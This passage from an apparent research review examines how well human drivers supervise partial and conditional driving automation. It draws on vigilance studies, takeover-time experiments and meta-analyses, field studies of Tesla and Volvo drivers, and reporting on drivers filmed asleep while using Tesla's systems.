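A device that checks only where drivers are looking would have passed almost all of them in the final two seconds, including those about to crash. Gaze is evidence only that a driver saw the object. To prevent the collision, the driver also had to realise that the car would not deal with it, and act.

Drivers' gaze over a longer period was more informative. Tivesten and colleagues examined the preceding half-hour and found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had looked at the road ahead comparatively little. Drivers were also more likely to crash if they reacted slowly to the attention reminders or kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road. How well these signs would work as a warning depends on how many safe drivers show them too. But they suggest that a device should look for patterns over many minutes, and that staring straight ahead is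 not always a good sign.

There was no traffic in the experiment, the obstacles were soft and the participants knew that researchers were watching from the back seat, so some may have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm. The drivers also rated their trust after they had either crashed or avoided crashing, which may have affected their answers, because those who had failed to steer had an obvious reason to say that the car seemed trustworthy. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association, not a proven cause.

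Holding the wheel may also help drivers handle other kinds of failure. Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017) tested a system that made drivers hold the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road, and those drivers coped better when the car drifted out of its lane without warning. A driver holding the wheel can feel it turn the wrong way and resist by reflex, but feels nothing unusual when the car drives steadily towards a bag in its path.

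Letting go of the steering may itself make a driver less ready to take over. A driver's gaze normally guides the hands from moment to moment, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes how automatic steering breaks that link. It cites an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which people whose car had been steering for them looked further ahead but drove less steadily when they took over to avoid an obstacle.

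### Distraction that did no measurable harm

Other researchers have found overseers who did well while paying much less attention. In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues had people supervise a team of simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. On average, participants were distracted almost half the time. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower and was distracted for almost a third of it. He periodically switched back to the vehicles, giving them just enough attention to help when needed. Four of the five best performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

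Slagle and Weinger (2009) studied a more dangerous setting in *Effects of Intraoperative Reading on Vigilance and Workload*. They observed anaesthetists in 172 operations. In 35% of them, the anaesthetist read for about a quarter of the time the patient was being kept unconscious. Nobody read while putting a patient to sleep or waking one up. To measure vigilance, the researchers switched on an alarm light at random times and recorded how long the anaesthetist took to respond. Anaesthetists who were reading responded no more slowly than those who were not.

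These results suggest that an overseer who reads is not always failing at the job. People in both studies chose when to look away, and appear to have chosen well. But an alarm light is itself a prompt, so Slagle and Weinger measured how receptive the anaesthetists were to prompts. Their result doesn't show whether a reader would have noticed a slow change in the patient that set off no alarm, which is what matters for an unannounced failure. In the vehicle simulation, a vehicle could usually wait a little for help, while a driver on the Volvo track had three seconds. Both studies therefore support a duty to respond, or a duty to check at intervals, for work that has quiet periods and tolerates some delay. They give little support for letting a driver read under partial automation.

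### Breaks, side tasks and the causes of missed failures

Different theories of why people miss things on a long watch lead to different advice. In one family of theories, watching uses up a limited mental resource. Grier and colleagues (2003) compared two sustained-attention tasks and found that performance fell in both. The two tasks also raised people's workload and stress to equal levels, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were doing the tasks without thinking. If watching does use up such a resource, overseers need shorter watches and proper rests, and any side task will make them miss more because it draws on the same resource.

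Even short rests can help. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Jenkins interrupted people for 30 seconds every five minutes, which greatly reduced the decline in their performance. Such breaks suit a control room with two people, where one can keep watch while the other rests, better than a car with only a driver, who would travel almost 600 metres during each break at 70 km/h.

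Boredom can also make people inattentive. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* collects studies in which people spent between 24% and 60% of their time on thoughts unrelated to what they were doing. Monotonous, easy or long tasks make this worse, so an overseer with too little to do may benefit from a modest side task that keeps their mind from wandering off altogether. National Academies Press reports that extra mental demands reduced the decline in some experiments, but that the benefit disappeared once demand rose above a rather low level. This may explain why a side task can help a bored observer, even though the extra tasks in the 1993 flight simulation left people missing two-thirds of the automation's failures.

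Making a machine less reliable would not necessarily stop its supervisor's mind from wandering. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) had 16 people supervise an obstacle-avoiding autopilot for 45 minutes at each of two levels of reliability. The participants' minds wandered about equally at both levels.

A low expectation of failure would explain the Volvo crashes better than tiredness or boredom, since the drivers were looking at the object and many reacted to it with surprise. It also fits much of the older research. Craig examined 30 published studies in 1978 and argued that observers begin by overestimating how common signals are, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation covers all the results, and think several causes usually operate together. But if low expectation is a large part of the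 problem, a rest or a side task will not solve it, because neither gives the overseer a reason to think the machine might fail.

### Planting failures to keep people alert

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even without a long watch. This matters for a real overseer, who may go for years between failures. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to search images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

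One answer is to plant harmless test failures among the real ones. Airport security already does this by inserting pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Several experiments suggest that it could work. People detect more signals when signals are frequent, according to National Academies Press, and those trained with frequent signals continue to do better even after signals become rare. Planted failures also make it possible to give overseers feedback, which helped Mackworth's observers, and to measure *w*, for which real failures are too rare. If an overseer caught 72 of 100 planted failures, the true rate for failures of that kind would probably lie within about nine percentage points of 72%.

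The last condition matters because overseers may learn to recognise the planted failures without getting better at noticing others. In *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked before such failures, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than when a failure was unpredictable. So expecting a particular failure helps people respond to it. But a manufacturer can plant only the failures it has thought of, and those it hasn't thought of are the most likely to come without a warning.

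Another difficulty is how often to plant failures. Laboratory signals often come dozens of times an hour, and one planted failure a week can't be assumed to have the same effect. Planting too many would annoy overseers and might teach them that an apparent failure is usually a test that will correct itself, which is the same expectation that kept the high-trust drivers waiting. In a car, the test also has to be safe if the driver misses it. The manufacturer could let the car drift slightly within an empty lane and correct it after two seconds, but it could not let the car drive at a stationary vehicle to see whether the driver brakes.

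## Driving experiments on how fast a distracted person takes over after a warning

A car that warns its driver spares them from having to notice a rare failure, the part of oversight that people do worst. The driver still has to put down a phone or a book, understand the traffic and act before the time budget runs out. Researchers have timed people doing this in well over a hundred experiments, most in driving simulators. The results help estimate *r*, the chance that an overseer handles an announced failure in time.

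### From the warning to a steady car

When a car issues a takeover request, a driver who is playing a game on a phone has to notice the signal, stop playing and look up. The driver then has to work out what is happening on the road, choose between braking and steering, act, and bring the car back to a steady course. Some of these steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while looking at the road. Each common measure covers only part of this process.

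| Step | Common measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the signal, drop the task | Time until the eyes leave the task | Whether the driver knows what the signal means |
| Look up | Time until the first look at the road | Whether the driver takes anything in |
| Get ready | Time until the hands touch the wheel | Whether the driver has a plan |
| Understand and choose | Glances at mirrors, checks over the shoulder | What the driver concluded from them |
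| Act | Takeover time | Whether the action was right |
| Stabilise the car | Peak acceleration, drift in the lane, closest approach to a collision | Which earlier step went wrong |

Drivers may touch the brake or nudge the wheel without meaning to. Many researchers therefore stop timing a takeover only when the wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. Others stop when the driver presses a button to switch the automation off, so takeover times from different experiments are not strictly comparable.

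The time a driver takes to put their hands on the wheel is weak evidence of readiness. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites findings that this time hardly changes from one traffic situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A quick first action can also be useless. In an experiment described in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing more to avoid a collision, which their takeover times alone would not have shown.

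### Five seconds or seven

Much of the later research builds on a 2013 experiment. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulator, where the car drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it issued a takeover request. For part of the drive, participants did a visual search task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console.

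After about 14 minutes, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed an accident blocking the right-hand lane. The takeover request sounded at the same moment. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. Another group drove the same road by hand and got no warning sound.

According to figures that Liang and colleagues list, drivers given five seconds' warning made their first deliberate move after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds made it after 2.9. The second group waited 0.8 seconds longer to act but still had 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre.

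Distracted drivers given seven seconds to take over still handled the car more roughly than attentive drivers given five. Drivers taking over from the automation produced accelerations averaging 6.8 metres per second squared with five seconds and 5.7 with seven, compared with 2.9 and 1.8 for those who had been driving by hand. Three of the drivers with five seconds were so overwhelmed that they stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Most of the distracted drivers who changed lanes didn't look over their shoulder first, and Gold and colleagues point out that a vehicle in the blind spot could have led to a crash with either warning time.

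After exclusions, the researchers analysed only 28 people who had used the automation and 13 who had not, and the difference in acceleration between the five-second and seven-second groups could be due to chance. Seven seconds nevertheless became a common warning time in later experiments, which is odd because people given seven seconds still drove markedly worse than people who had never stopped driving.

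### Taking over without any hurry

Most takeovers in ordinary use would be less urgent, such as when a motorway exit approaches. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, had 26 drivers take back control in a simulator with no hazard ahead, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* gives the range of takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Drivers who had been reading were slower on average, and their times varied more.

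A review of earlier experiments by the same two researchers found an average takeover time of about three seconds. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues found that removing time pressure delayed takeover by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver had been doing.

The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have finished reading a paragraph first, and might have been much faster in an emergency. But someone who takes their time over a routine request will also respond slowly to an urgent one that sounds the same. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) advises designers to plan for the whole range of times instead of the average.

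Drivers need time to return to normal driving after they take hold of the controls. In an experiment by Merat and colleagues (2014), the automation switched itself off without an advance request to take over. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, reports a lag of 10 to 15 seconds before drivers resumed control, and suggests that the lack of a request may have contributed. Merat and colleagues also found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane, during which a car at 110 km/h travels more than a kilometre.

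### What lengthens a takeover

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, which had 4,556 participants in total. The average takeover times in the 520 conditions tested ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their mean was 2.72 seconds.

Comparing averages between experiments can mislead, because a laboratory that gives drivers a phone may also give them more time to take over. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment that ideally differed in only one way. They then fitted all 520 averages with a statistical model that allowed for differences between experiments. Where these methods agree, the result is fairly secure.

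Urgency had one of the largest effects. Within experiments, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had a larger time budget. The review's explanation is that drivers may be able to act quickly but have no reason to. Those who have time may check the mirrors or adjust the seat first, so a takeover can be slow because the driver is being careful or fast because the situation is an emergency.

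People also got faster with practice, taking over a full second sooner the second time in an experiment than the first. They were about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. An owner whose car hands back control at the end of every traffic jam would get plenty of practice at routine takeovers, but perhaps none at emergencies such as avoiding a crashed lorry.

The type of warning mattered mainly when the car gave only a visual one, which a driver looking at a phone may never see. Adding a sound or vibration made drivers 1.41 seconds faster, although few experiments tested this.

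Surrounding traffic added about half a second. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose results Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers who were doing nothing else took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. Talking on the phone added only 0.15 seconds on average across young and old drivers and three levels of traffic. A time budget that suits an empty road may therefore be too short for a busy one, whatever the driver is doing.

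### Side tasks in order of cost

Tasks that occupy the hands delay drivers most. In Zhang and colleagues' direct comparisons, using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time, while looking at something that did not need to be held, such as a mounted screen, added only 0.29 seconds. Their model of all the experiments gives smaller delays, about 0.6 seconds for the device and 0.2 for the visual task. Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no significant effect.

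Other meta-analyses support this order. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers' takeover time* (2024) covers 42 papers and found that tasks involving the eyes, mind and hands delayed drivers more than tasks involving only the eyes and mind. *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation* (Shi, 2024) reports that Weaver and DeLucia's meta-analysis also found longer takeovers after handheld and visually demanding tasks. *Overall effects of non-driving related activities' characteristics on takeover performance* (Shi and Bengler) found longer takeovers after tasks that drivers must put away and tasks that block their view of the road. These analyses share some experiments, so they are not independent confirmations.

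| Activity before the request | Average delay | Quality of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Listening or talking | Little or none | Driver can watch the road, but a heavy mental load may lead to harsh braking or steering |
| Reading or watching a fixed screen | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds | Driver has not seen the traffic and may skip checks |
| Holding a phone or tablet | 0.6 to 1.3 seconds | As for a fixed screen, with an object to put down |
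| Reclining | No reliable separate figure | Driver may adjust the seat while already driving |
| Resting awake with eyes closed | 1.2 seconds, from few experiments | Driver has not seen the traffic |
| Sleeping | Probably longer than for closed eyes | Driver may be groggy after waking |

Each delay is an average, measured against roughly the same situation without the activity. The order is less certain towards the bottom. Reclining comes after holding a phone because the driver has to move the whole body, not because anyone has shown that it takes more time. The experiment by Gold and colleagues is an exception to the pattern. Holding the tablet made no significant difference there, though a sample of 28 could easily miss a difference of a second or less.

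The table lists speed and quality separately because an activity can worsen one without affecting the other. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under high mental load or with short time budgets responded quickly but dangerously. A driver absorbed in a difficult phone call might brake as soon as the warning sounds, without checking whether a lorry is close behind.

A rule against holding devices has the best support of any rule on side tasks. Zhang and colleagues recommend one wherever takeovers can be urgent, and suggest mounted displays instead. A designer can partly enforce the rule by showing films and messages on the car's own screen. Drivers take over about a second sooner when they aren't holding a device, but fast and slow drivers differ by much more than that, so a mounted screen would not make a very short warning time safe.

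### Closed eyes and sleep

The figure for closed eyes comes from at most five experiments, in which researchers told people to close their eyes. Most of these people were presumably awake and waiting for the signal.

People who have just woken often remain groggy for several minutes, an effect called sleep inertia. Takeover time may not reflect this, because a driver startled awake might grab the wheel within a few seconds but still be unable to judge a gap in the next lane. An experiment on sleeping drivers would therefore have to track their driving well beyond their first action and include situations where braking immediately is the wrong choice.

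Drivers may well sleep if a car lets them. Shi describes a survey of 39 people who had just ridden on a German motorway in what they believed was a self-driving car. Five listed sleeping among the things they would do if their own car had such a system. In a simulator experiment by Hecht and colleagues, one of 20 participants fell asleep. These samples are too small to estimate how common sleep would be, but even a few sleepers matter if they account for most of the very late takeovers.

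### A hidden driver in the back of the car

Shi and Bengler's experiment, like the Volvo experiment, used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a driver in the back seat stands in for a working automated system. Participants believed that a Volkswagen van was driving itself, while the hidden driver steered it behind another car through a staged traffic jam on a test track.

Participants played Tetris, watched a documentary, or read a text and typed a summary. Each activity ended with a takeover request. At the last request, the car in front moved aside and revealed an inflatable car in the lane.

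Five of the 38 participants (13%) took more than ten seconds to take over. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%. Drivers took over fastest after playing Tetris, even though it occupies the eyes and hands. Shi attributes this to the game making similar mental demands to driving, which would make switching to driving easier. If that is right, classifying tasks only by whether they occupy the eyes and hands leaves out their mental similarity to driving, although one experiment with three activities cannot establish how much that similarity matters.

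The videos from inside the car were more worrying than the takeover times. In 46.4% of the videos the researchers could evaluate, the driver did something unsafe during or after the takeover. Some moved the seat back into position or switched off the interior light in the dark while already driving. Some steered round the inflatable car without looking at the next lane. The researchers had instructed each participant individually just before the ride, which is more instruction than many new car buyers are likely to get.

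The car travelled at no more than 60 km/h, so a driver who fumbled had more time to recover than at motorway speed. But the low speed may also have made some participants feel less need to hurry.

### Why an average cannot set the time budget

How many takeovers come too late depends on how widely drivers' takeover times vary. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, includes results from an experiment by Belderbos (2015) in which drivers who had not been supervising the car had ten seconds to take over. The average takeover time was 5.86 seconds in one condition, with a standard deviation of 1.57 seconds, and 5.87 seconds in another, with a standard deviation of 4.01 seconds.

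To estimate the share of late drivers, one has to assume a shape for the distribution. Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so a log-normal distribution is a reasonable choice. In this distribution, the logarithm of the time follows the familiar bell curve, whose centre *m* and spread *s* follow from the published figures:

*s*² = ln(1 + (standard deviation / mean)²)

*m* = ln(mean) − *s*²/2

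For the condition with the wider spread, *s* is 0.619 and *m* is 1.578. The logarithm of ten seconds is 2.303, which is (2.303 − 1.578) / 0.619 = 1.17 spreads above the centre. About 12% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about one driver in eight would take longer than ten seconds. The same calculation for the other condition gives 1.5%, or about one driver in 65, although the averages differ by a hundredth of a second.

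The estimated share of late takeovers depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A bell curve would put 15% of drivers beyond ten seconds in the condition with the wider spread, but it would also imply that 7% took over before the request. The choice of distribution matters more when estimating rarer, longer delays. A manufacturer therefore cannot use an experiment with 30 people and a formula to establish that fewer than one takeover in 10,000 will be late.

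Takeover times also vary more in conditions where the average is slower. Across 397 of the conditions that Zhang and colleagues collected, the correlation between the average takeover time and its standard deviation was 0.82. In an invented example, takeover times follow a log-normal distribution with an average of three seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, so 0.3% of drivers need more than ten seconds. If a side task doubled the average but left the standard deviation unchanged, that share would rise to 1.4%. If the standard deviation doubled too, the share would rise to 9.4%, about 35 times the original.

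### Choosing a time budget

Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds to take over after a warning, and UN Regulation 157 sets the same time as the legal minimum before an ordinary minimal-risk manoeuvre. Researchers have not agreed on a better number. Liang and colleagues found recommendations ranging from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because experimenters had different aims. Wan and Wu tested times from 3 to 60 seconds and considered ten acceptable for takeovers that were both safe and efficient. The elderly drivers whom Yin and Pan asked preferred 45 seconds to 15.

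Liang and colleagues propose that the car should adapt the budget to the driver and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the part of the time budget that remains after the driver's first action. It gives the driver time to complete the manoeuvre and covers errors in the prediction. Across the experiments compared, subtracting the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds from the recommended budget left an average buffer of six seconds. More than two-thirds of the budget therefore came after the point at which most experiments stop timing. Li and colleagues tested buffers of three to six seconds and found that four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below their chosen limit.

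A takeover request can come too early. A driver who gets one long before anything visible has changed may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the time budget grows beyond the predicted takeover time, and to worsen again when it becomes needlessly long. They describe this pattern only qualitatively and do not say how much time is best.

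An adaptive budget also requires the car to foresee the problem. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. If its sensors detect a hazard closer than that, the driver has less than ten seconds, even if the car correctly predicts that the driver needs longer. In *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) therefore limits adaptive budgets to planned takeovers and leaves sudden hazards to automatic manoeuvres. An adaptive budget would help a driver who is reading a newspaper before an exit, but would do little if the car had just detected an obstacle.

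### How far the experiments reach

Only five of the 129 experiments in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis took place in a real car. Simulators may lengthen takeover times because responding slowly carries no risk, but they may also shorten them because participants know that researchers are waiting for something to happen. Liang and colleagues calculated from figures reported by Favarò and others that test drivers of automated cars in California took about 1.1 seconds on average over 1,143 takeovers. Those drivers' job was to be ready, so their times don't show how quickly an owner reading a book would take over.

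Practice probably also makes the published averages too favourable. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same participants went through several conditions, and people are about a second faster after their first takeover. Sessions are also short. Participants in the 2013 simulator experiment had been in automated mode for only a quarter of an hour, much less than on a long night drive. Zhang and colleagues could not analyse drowsiness or the length of the drive because many papers did not report them.

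Many samples are young, since universities recruit students and companies recruit their own staff. This may not matter much, because six experiments compared younger groups with older ones, some with an average age around 70, and found no clear difference in takeover time. However, few participants were over 80, and older people who volunteer for a simulator may be fitter than those who don't.

People who never respond to the warning have no takeover time, so researchers leave them out of the average, which then describes only those who took over. For a safety rule, the people who never respond are the most important participants, and experimenters should report their share separately.

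Most importantly, the car nearly always warned the driver, issuing a takeover request in 486 of the 520 conditions. When researchers compared driving with and without a request in the same experiment, drivers took over 0.58 seconds faster with one. Across all conditions, drivers averaged 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 seconds without one, but experiments without a request tended to involve partial automation, in which the driver is supposed to be watching already. Even the 34 conditions without a request provide little evidence about a driver who has been reading for an hour when the car misses an obstacle.

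A real car may also warn its driver too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two vehicles in situations that exceeded the limits of their automated steering. One warned the driver to take over 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average takeover time among all 520 conditions in the meta-analysis, which was 0.69 seconds.

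## How drivers behave with partial automation on ordinary roads

A driver supervising partial automation on a commute, unlike a participant in a takeover experiment, may go months without having to prevent a crash and decides alone how closely to watch.

In 2013 Google lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways, for use on their commutes. The employees had agreed to keep watching the road and knew that cameras were filming them. According to two former Google engineers, the cameras recorded people climbing into the back seat, climbing out of an open window and kissing while the car was moving. The trial persuaded Google to abandon the motorway system and work on cars that would need no driver at all. Google never published a count of how many employees did such things, so the evidence from the trial is anecdotal.

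### Longer looks away from the road

Later researchers measured driver behavior through naturalistic driving studies. They fitted cars with cameras and sensors, let people drive as usual, and then recorded from the video where drivers looked and what they did with their hands.

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people commuting on a busy interstate in a Tesla Model S for a week and told them to use Autopilot, Tesla's partial automation, as much as they felt comfortable. The drivers spent 74% of their glance time on the road ahead and 13% on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so was the longest total time they looked away during a cluster of glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may make drivers more willing to take occasional very long looks away. An average can obscure these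 looks, which are the most likely to coincide with a failure.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) analysed 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off on a highway without any emergency. With Autopilot on, drivers made longer off-road glances than in manual driving, and fewer off-road glances related to driving. Their most frequent and longest glances were down or at the centre of the dashboard for reasons unrelated to driving, and 22% of these lasted more than two seconds. At 110 km/h a car covers 61 metres in two seconds, about twice the distance that a driver in the 1967 visor experiments was willing to drive blind. Glances at the road lasted about as long as in manual driving, so drivers did not compensate for looking away longer.

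These glances came from the moments around a driver's decision to take back control, and drivers may behave differently in the middle of a long stretch. Another 2021 paper, *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, included those stretches for 16 Tesla owners. Glances downwards and to the centre of the dashboard rose above 18% immediately after the owners switched Autopilot on, and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%. Boredom probably doesn't explain such a quick change. According to ScienceAlert, MIT researchers who studied Autopilot suggested that drivers may misunderstand what the system can do, and that its good performance reinforces the misunderstanding.

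### Whether inattention grows over weeks

For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), Reagan, Teoh and colleagues lent a Volvo S90 to ten volunteers. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, and the driver is supposed to keep hold of the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, ran the study with MIT. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the video and had all the Volvo footage recoded. According to the corrected figures in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

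*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. Each driver had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as their own for four weeks. An earlier version, *Rinse and repeat* (2024), reports the share of motorway driving time they spent on side tasks involving the eyes and hands, such as eating, grooming or using a phone or the car's screen.

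| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% |

Groups A and B at first did fewer side tasks with Pilot Assist than without it, then more than tripled their side tasks with it in the second fortnight. But they hardly used the system. Group B's figure of 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving shared between ten people, so one long side task, such as eating breakfast, could account for much of the rise. Group A's figure comes from about an hour of driving, and its increase could be due to chance. Drivers also used automation less in the second fortnight. Those who distrusted it may have stopped using it, which would give the more trusting drivers greater weight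 in the average.

Group C drove with Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, so its figures are the most reliable. Its drivers were highly distracted from the start and did not become more so, but the difference from manual driving was statistically clear only in the first fortnight. To take part, they had to drive at least 100 motorway miles a week. Their training emphasised the benefits of the system, and their cars had newer software with more insistent reminders to hold the wheel. Because all of these conditions changed at once, it is unclear why they were so distracted. They were not mostly texting, since they manipulated a phone for less than 1% of their time with Pilot Assist, although they held one for 9% of all their driving.

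In a second study by IIHS and MIT, *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people who had never used partial automation as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering 12,161 miles on Autopilot. Between the first week and the fourth, initial attention reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of reminders that escalated to louder warnings fell by 64%. Around the initial reminders, drivers spent more of their time on unrelated activities and looking away from the road. They had learned how long they could be inattentive before the warnings escalated, and took shorter but more frequent breaks from watching.

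Four of the 14 drivers ignored the warnings for so long that Autopilot locked them out for the rest of the trip. This happened 16 times, 12 of them to the same driver. A group average is therefore a poor guide to the few drivers who take the greatest risks. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the periods around reminders, and don't know whether behaviour had stabilised by the fourth week.

Reagan and colleagues, however, describe work by McDonnell and others, who measured drivers' mental workload before and after six weeks of using partial automation. After six weeks, workload was higher with the system on than in manual driving, and it had fallen since the first drive only on an undemanding interstate. Some drivers may therefore work harder at supervising as they learn a system's faults, at least on difficult roads. Overall, the studies show that many drivers watch less with partial automation,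 but they provide weaker evidence that attention keeps declining week after week.

### What drivers believe they may do

Many drivers who do other things while partial automation is on don't think of this as neglecting a duty. In a survey cited by Mueller and colleagues, regular users tended to do forbidden things more often and for longer with the system on, and believed that doing them was safer than during manual driving. Many found attention reminders only mildly annoying. Many owners also misunderstood the lockout that follows ignored warnings, including some whose own cars had one. Surveys depend on what people are willing to admit, but they can reveal beliefs that a camera can't record, such as the belief that the car makes texting safe.

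Manufacturers help form such beliefs. Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also obeys traffic signals and changes lanes, but it is still partial automation. Tesla says that both FSD and Autopilot require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has been more permissive. He said at a shareholder meeting in November 2025 that Tesla would look at its safety statistics and allow drivers to text within a month or two, as TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows* reports. When a user asked on 4 December whether the latest version already allowed texting, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes."

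Safety experts told Fortune (2025) that texting at the wheel would be illegal, and Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* notes that all but one US state ban it. In his reply, Musk also asks the driver to judge when the traffic is safe enough to stop watching, but that judgement goes out of date as soon as the driver looks down.

The mixed messages continued in 2026. In September, Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* that Musk had amplified a video of a 98-year-old who admitted to not watching the road. In November, Musk said that the system gave older people safer mobility. Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla's fine print required the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road, and that the drivers who need the system most may be the least able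 to supervise it. Tesla kept the product's American name but renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

### Drivers filmed asleep

NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep or otherwise disengaged at the wheel of moving Teslas. In *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, Popa (2026) reports that people had posted 17 of them in 2026, and that drivers in California had received 13 citations. One owner told NBC News that he sleeps while the system drives, and that "as it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away."

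The videos show that some drivers appear to sleep, but not how many. People post striking footage, a few of the drivers may be acting, and nobody films most sleeping drivers. The owner's explanation is more useful than the count because it describes how making a system safer can lead people to oversee it less well.

On 9 September 2026 Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, wrote to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* reports that he gave Duffy until 30 September to answer five questions. Among other things, he asked whether the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), knew of the videos and had evaluated Tesla's safeguards. He also objected to the car's message encouraging drivers it detects as drowsy to "stay focused with FSD".

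NHTSA had similarly warned Tesla that the feature might promote FSD to drowsy or otherwise impaired people. It asked whether Tesla still stood by its instruction to remain attentive, and how the company reconciled this with "conflicting public statements". Automatic steering might well make a drowsy driver safer for the next minute, but over the next half-hour it removes the task that was helping to keep the driver awake, while the driver must still catch the system's errors.

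### Whether distraction leads to crashes

Filming can show what drivers habitually do when no experimenter is giving them instructions, but not whether a particular glance would have been fatal. That depends on what happened on the road during the glance, and usually nothing did. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 to 90 million miles driven. The trips that Reagan and colleagues analysed came to about 8,600 miles, too few to detect even a large increase in the risk of death.

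Research on manual driving doesn't settle the matter either. Distraction involving the eyes and hands raises the risk of a crash in an ordinary car, but a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead may protect a driver who looks down. Reagan and colleagues accept that a side task should be safer with this support, all else being equal, but say that nobody has demonstrated it. Even if the drivers in the survey are right that texting is less dangerous with the system on, they could be in more danger overall because they text more.

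A rough calculation shows how much protection the automation would have to provide. Suppose that a side task triples the risk of a crash, and take group C's figures for the first fortnight, rounded to 15% of the time in manual driving and 32% with Pilot Assist. If the automation gave no protection, the average risk, as a multiple of that for attentive driving, would be

by hand: 0.85 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.30

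with Pilot Assist: 0.68 + 0.32 × 3 = 1.64

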